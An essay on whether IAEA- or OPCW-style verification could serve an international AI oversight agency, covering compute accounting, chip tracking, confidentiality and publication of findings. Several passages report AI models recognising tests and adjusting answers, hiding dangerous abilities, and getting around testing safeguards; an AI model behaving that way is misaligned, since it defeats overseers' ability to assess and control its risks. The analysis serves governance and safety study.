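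## Would the IAEA or OPCW arrangement suit AI risk assessment?

If an international body had a list of the most capable AI models and the data centres that train them, it could report how many it had checked. Researchers have proposed several ways to create such a list, and some governments are now interested. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models before release. They also asked UN members to consider a new body to set standards and verify compliance (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), refers to recent cases of AI systems getting around testing safeguards.

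The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have also asked for independent testing, but under a US-led body, according to Constantin's *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (2026).

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, found many proposals for an "IAEA for AI", but most analyses also stressed how different the nuclear and AI fields are.

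### What the proposals would declare and publish

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes international oversight built on national rules. Companies would tell their own governments about large training runs and data centres, describe their security and share the results of safety tests. An International AI Agency would monitor the national systems, and a country without the agency's certificate could not import advanced AI chips. Auditors of the largest data centres would receive anonymised reports on how the chips were used. One method is to send a puzzle to a random chip and time the answer. A late answer could mean that the chip is busy with an unreported training run, but the auditor learns nothing about what the chip is computing.

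Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, went further and drafted a whole treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at all mental tasks. The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and requires approval for runs above 10²². Each member would have to declare:

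- every planned run above 10²² FLOP, with its code, its data and an estimate of its size;
- every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (an AI chip made by Nvidia), with its location and, where possible, serial numbers, updated at least every 90 days.

A technical body would act as a secretariat, under a council whose only members at first would be the United States and China.

Like paragraph 5 of the IAEA's model agreement, the draft's confidentiality clause requires the technical body to protect commercial and state secrets. But it leaves out that paragraph's ban on publishing without the consent of the Board and the states concerned. The head of the technical body could publish detailed information from tests if this might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. That seems to give the head more freedom than the IAEA's Director General has. However, any council member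 could veto the technical body's decisions, so the United States or China could probably stop a publication.

The draft does not provide for a yearly public statement. Scher and colleagues point out that confidentiality has not prevented the IAEA from publishing detailed reports. The IAEA does this for a few countries under suspicion, when the Board agrees, but not for most others.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task of checking such declarations much as the IAEA distinguishes correct declarations from complete ones. Inspectors would have to verify the declared uses of large groups of chips and establish that there were no undeclared uses. The evidence could come from security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between them, sensors that measure power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national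 intelligence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also considers simpler methods, such as sending inspectors to count chips and install cameras.

| Proposal | What developers or states would declare | Who would see it | What the public would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's agency | Large training runs, data centres, security measures and test results | Mainly the developer's own government, with anonymised reports for auditors | Probably which countries had a certificate |
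| Draft agreement | Training runs above 10²² FLOP and all but the smallest groups of chips | The technical body, the United States and China, with summaries of some test results for other members | Nothing routinely, though the head of the technical body could publish in an emergency |
| The two verification studies | How large groups of chips are used | Inspectors, or devices that check the records without revealing them | Possibly just whether a developer had followed the rules |

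### Can anyone count AI?

Rost (2026) raises the most basic objection to all these plans in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and measure uranium, but there is "no equivalent" for AI capabilities. A test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but cannot prove that it is unable to. Rost adds that nuclear inspectors do not need to match the abilities of what they inspect, whereas people who test an AI system may have to.

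IAEA inspectors cannot prove that a country has no secret enrichment plant, just as testers cannot prove that an AI model has no dangerous abilities. The IAEA's broader conclusion about a country rests on finding no sign of such a plant. But inspectors can at least measure the nuclear material that the country declares, while testers have no comparable quantity to start from.

Supporters of an agency reply that it could count computing hardware and training runs instead. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. Chips are easier to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and a data centre with 100,000 AI chips is hard to hide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) mentions a comparison with the OPCW's control of chemical precursors. Like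 the precursor thiodiglycol, an AI chip has many lawful uses, so inspectors would have to find out where it went and how its owner used it.

Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, and inspectors verify as many entries as they can. They then check whether the unverified remainder is too small for a violation. This resembles the calculation of material unaccounted for at a plutonium plant:

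Unverified computing = (1 − v) × N × r × t

Here v is the share of the computing that inspectors have verified, N is the number of chips, r is each chip's operations per second, and t is the time in seconds. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 achieves about 10¹⁵ operations per second in training. The table shows how much computing inspectors would have to verify over 90 days to rule out a banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

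| Chips in the data centre | Possible computing in 90 days | Share that inspectors must verify |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 87% |
| 10,000 | 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 98.7% |
| 100,000 | 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 99.87% |

A small percentage of a large total can hide a violation, as at a large plutonium plant. A developer could also spread a banned run over several periods or data centres. Monitoring would therefore have to be very accurate, and much of the equipment for it does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that people could get around the chip features and external devices until much more research is done.

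The limit would also allow more capable models over time as training methods improved. Eight kilograms of plutonium, by contrast, will be as useful for a bomb in ten years as it is today. According to Scher and colleagues, better methods have cut the computing needed for a given level of AI capability to about a third each year. If that continued for three years, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that now takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The draft agreement therefore also bans research into more efficient training, but inspectors would find that research much harder to detect than a data centre.

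Counting can therefore show whether a developer kept to a limit on computing, but not how dangerous its models are. Baker and colleagues similarly warn that verifying a technical rule does not show whether the rule achieves its purpose. Rost's objection is weak against a treaty that limits computing but much stronger against an agency that is supposed to assess risk.

### Duties and violations

The IAEA can report a breach because states have accepted specific duties, but no international agreement places duties on AI developers. The comparison in *The Hardware-Level Governance* also has a political limit, since the IAEA depends on states' consent and cannot enforce its findings alone.

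Belfield proposes making access to chips depend on joining. The IAEA offers a similar bargain, and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends the agency's combination of inspections and technical assistance as a model for AI. But the threat of losing chip imports would work best on countries that develop little advanced AI, and less well on the United States, where Nvidia designs most AI chips, or China, which is building its own supply chain.

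An AI agency's most important work would be in the United States and China. The IAEA has never had to verify that either country was not making nuclear weapons, because safeguards are voluntary for the nuclear-weapon states, and this seriously weakens the nuclear comparison. The Chemical Weapons Convention is the better precedent because it binds all its members equally, and the United States and Russia both destroyed their declared stockpiles under OPCW inspection.

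Governments would also have to agree on what counts as a violation. They could not take a definition from developers' safety policies, which share no threshold for a dangerous capability, according to a METR survey that Rost cites. The draft agreement defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a capability no inspector could safely test. It therefore presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. That gives inspectors a clear rule, but it could treat a large, harmless model as a violation and miss a small, dangerous one.

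An agency could avoid some of this difficulty by reporting risks without deciding whether anyone had broken a rule. Governments would then need to agree only on which tests to run and how to describe the results.

### Access, and governments that can read the detail

AI developers have even more reason than chemical companies to fear inspection, because an AI model is a set of files and anyone who copies them has the finished product. An inspector who learns how a centrifuge works would still need materials and engineers to build one.

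The draft agreement bans inspectors from removing data or storage devices from training sites. Baker and colleagues would prefer technology that checks a developer's records without revealing the model, data or code. Such a device might report only that the chips had done what the developer declared. Both the developer and the foreign government would have to trust the device, but each would suspect the other of tampering with it.

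Under the draft, the technical body would give the United States and China everything it received. Each government could then check the other's compliance itself, which is an advantage over the IAEA's system. Other members would get much less, perhaps only summaries of test results, although they would face the same risks. The OPCW does better here, since it sends declarations to all its members. The draft would also let the American and Chinese governments learn a lot about each other's companies. No member would gain access to models it had not trained unless their owner agreed, but training code can be valuable too.

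Either of the two governments could also block an inspection of itself. The draft allows challenge inspections, with access within 24 hours, but only if the whole council agrees.

Many governments would struggle to use detailed information about AI, because AI expertise is scarcer than expertise in chemistry. The leaders who signed the September statement recognised this problem and asked for countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted testing.

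Inspectors would probably also need help from insiders and intelligence agencies. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) points out that the discoveries of secret nuclear work in Iraq and Iran depended partly on such sources. Governments with intelligence about a foreign developer would face the same dilemma about whether to disclose it as they do over nuclear sites. Company staff may be a better source in AI, because many of them worry about the technology and the draft would offer whistleblowers asylum and legal protection.

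### Outside laboratories for models

An AI agency could split its tests between outside laboratories, as the OPCW does with samples. It would have one advantage, since it could give every laboratory an exact copy of the same model. It could also give them the results of a training run to check. Scher and Thiergart suggest repeating parts of a declared run in a data centre that all sides trust not to leak secrets.

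The agency would need proof that the laboratories were testing the same model that the developer was using. This is like establishing where a soil sample came from. Scher and Thiergart propose running the model in protected hardware that can confirm the model's identity without revealing its contents, but they doubt that present chips are secure enough to resist a determined government.

A harder problem is that a model, unlike a soil sample, can behave differently during a test. Rost reports that the most advanced models can recognise tests with up to 80% accuracy and adjust their answers. If two laboratories used similar tests, the adjusted answers could mislead both, so their agreement would be less reassuring than matching results for a nerve agent.

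The OPCW's proficiency tests offer a way to find out how good the laboratories are. An organiser could train one model with a hidden dangerous ability and another without it, then ask each laboratory to tell them apart. The second model would act like the blank sample in a chemical test. If the agency published the grades by name, as the OPCW does, outsiders would have some evidence of each laboratory's skill even when they could not see the results of a real case. But a laboratory that succeeded with an artificial example might still fail with a more capable model.

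### The evidence belongs to companies

Because treaties bind governments, an AI company's secrets would probably reach an international agency through the company's government, as a chemical plant's do. The government would decide how to classify the information. Under a rule like paragraph 5 of the IAEA's model agreement, the agency could publish the information only with the government's consent, and the company would have no say.

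If publication required a government's consent, the government might block an unfavourable finding to protect an important national company, or agree to publish information that the company had good reason to keep secret. It might also be unclear which government had to consent. A developer can have its headquarters in one country and train its models in another, and both governments could claim to be "directly concerned".

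AI developers would also want better protection than the chemical industry received. They may have much more to lose from one leak, since Belfield expected the largest training runs to cost billions and then tens of billions of dollars. They could reasonably ask for compensation after a leak and for the right to start an investigation themselves, neither of which the OPCW offers.

But an agency that tried too hard to please the industry might lose its independence. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns of this danger. The danger is greater with five AI developers than with the thousands of plants that the OPCW inspects, because if one of the five stopped cooperating voluntarily, the agency would lose much of its evidence. A legal duty to cooperate would make it easier for the agency to publish a finding that a developer disliked.

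### A yearly statement would come too late

The IAEA published its conclusions for 2019 in June 2020, so the public might have had to wait 17 months to learn about a problem from January 2019. Conclusions this late are still useful for nuclear facilities, which change slowly, but AI models change too quickly. According to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, by the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks. At that rate, it would release about 40 more in 17 months. Even if that pace was exceptional, many of the models covered in a yearly statement would be out of date by the time it was published.

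A conclusion about a model can also become wrong even if the model hasn't changed. Scher and colleagues note that someone might greatly improve an old model's performance by discovering a new way to prompt it. The agency would therefore have to date each conclusion, state which version it tested, and reconsider old conclusions when testing methods improved.

The OPCW's reports on individual cases are a better precedent for this. The OPCW presented its findings on Salisbury to its Executive Council about six weeks after the poisoning, and METR's investigators published their report on OpenAI's agents about six weeks after the main events. Six weeks would still be slow for a model already in use, which is one reason to test models before release.

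A yearly statement could still cover matters that change more slowly, such as whether a developer had declared all its data centres and given inspectors access. *The Open-Weight Paradox* raises the concern that AI develops too fast for diplomacy to keep up. Separating the yearly statement from short findings on models would help, because governments could negotiate the inspection rules once and the secretariat could then publish findings without a new decision each time.

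### One developer among five

The IAEA can report a problem in "one state" without revealing much, because a random guess among some 190 states would have only about a 0.5% chance of being right. Belfield thought that an international system could concentrate on five to ten companies. If a report then mentioned "one developer", a random guess would have a 10% to 20% chance of being right.

Readers would do better than guess which developer the finding was about. They might know that only two of the five had released a new model that year, or that only one had a data centre in the country the report mentioned. The other four would also have a strong reason to deny publicly that the finding was about them, because customers might otherwise suspect them. If all four did so honestly, readers would know it was about the fifth. Governments have less reason to deny an anonymous IAEA finding, since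 few people suspect any particular country.

Pooled results or vague descriptions would protect the developer's identity, but could hide a serious problem. For serious findings, it would be more honest to name the developer after giving it a short, fixed period to correct mistakes and fix any security weakness.

### One invented finding in two forms

Suppose an agency monitors five developers, A to E, and tests whether their models can break into company networks. Governments have agreed that a model needs extra safeguards if it completes more than 10 of 40 hacking tasks. Developer C declares that its new model completes 6. Two outside laboratories, working separately, get results of 17 and 19.

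A sensor failed at Developer C's main data centre, which has 10,000 chips, so the inspectors could verify only 97% of its computing over 90 days. The remaining 3% could amount to 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the limit in the draft agreement.

In the style of the IAEA's yearly statement, the agency might publish this:

> For Developers A, B, D and E, the secretariat found no indication of undeclared training or of models above the agreed limits. On this basis, it concluded that all their models remained within those limits. For Developer C, the secretariat could not draw this conclusion.

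An OPCW-style report would concentrate on the facts and leave out the name:

> The secretariat inspected 21 data centres and arranged tests of 14 models. Test results for one model exceeded the agreed limit. At one data centre, inspectors could not verify all the declared computing.

| Audience | IAEA-style conclusion | OPCW-style factual report |
|---|---|---|
| Developer C and its government | The test results and the problem at the data centre | The same |
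| Agency staff | Full details for those who evaluate Developer C | Full details for those who need them |
| Member governments | A restricted report on why the agency could not draw its conclusion, but not necessarily the test scores | Developer C's declaration without its trade secrets, and the facts needed to compare it with the test results |
| The public | Developer C's name, but not what went wrong | What went wrong, but not the name or whether both problems concerned the same developer |

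The IAEA-style version would be more useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy software from Developer C. But the hospital could not tell whether the agency had found a dangerous model or just a broken sensor. Ukraine had a similar problem in 2025, when it lost the IAEA's broader conclusion for reasons outside its control.

Readers of an OPCW-style report would learn that a model with strong hacking abilities existed, but not whose it was. Member governments would have more evidence on which to base their own view.

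The agency could combine the useful parts of both arrangements by naming Developer C and giving a short standard reason for each problem, such as "test result above the limit" or "incomplete records at one data centre". These reasons would not reveal the model's code, the hacking tasks or the location of the data centre. The agency might have to delay publishing the test result until Developer C had added safeguards, because criminals could otherwise learn which model to use.

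### When to publish "no conclusion"

The agency would sometimes have to publish that it could draw no conclusion. This could mean several different things:

- The agency had no right to carry out the necessary checks, as in states with the original small quantities protocol.
- It had the right to check, but could not get access, as in Iran.
- It carried out all its checks, but the tests were too weak to support a conclusion.

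In AI, weak tests would probably be a common reason for drawing no conclusion. Suppose Developer C's model had instead completed 4 tasks at one laboratory and 5 at the other, but the laboratories had seen signs that it recognised the tests. The agency could accurately report "no indication" of a dangerous ability, but many readers would take this to mean that the model was safe. It would be better for the agency to report that it could draw no conclusion because the model might have hidden its abilities.

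The agency would also need to publish the reason each time. Otherwise a developer that expected a bad result could refuse the test and receive the same label as one that had cooperated fully. Refusing would do that developer little harm, and other developers might refuse too.

If every model received "no conclusion", readers would soon ignore the phrase. The agency could prevent this by using it only for the question that testing had not settled. For example, it could conclude that Developer C had declared all its data centres and admitted inspectors, but report "no conclusion" on how well the model could hack.
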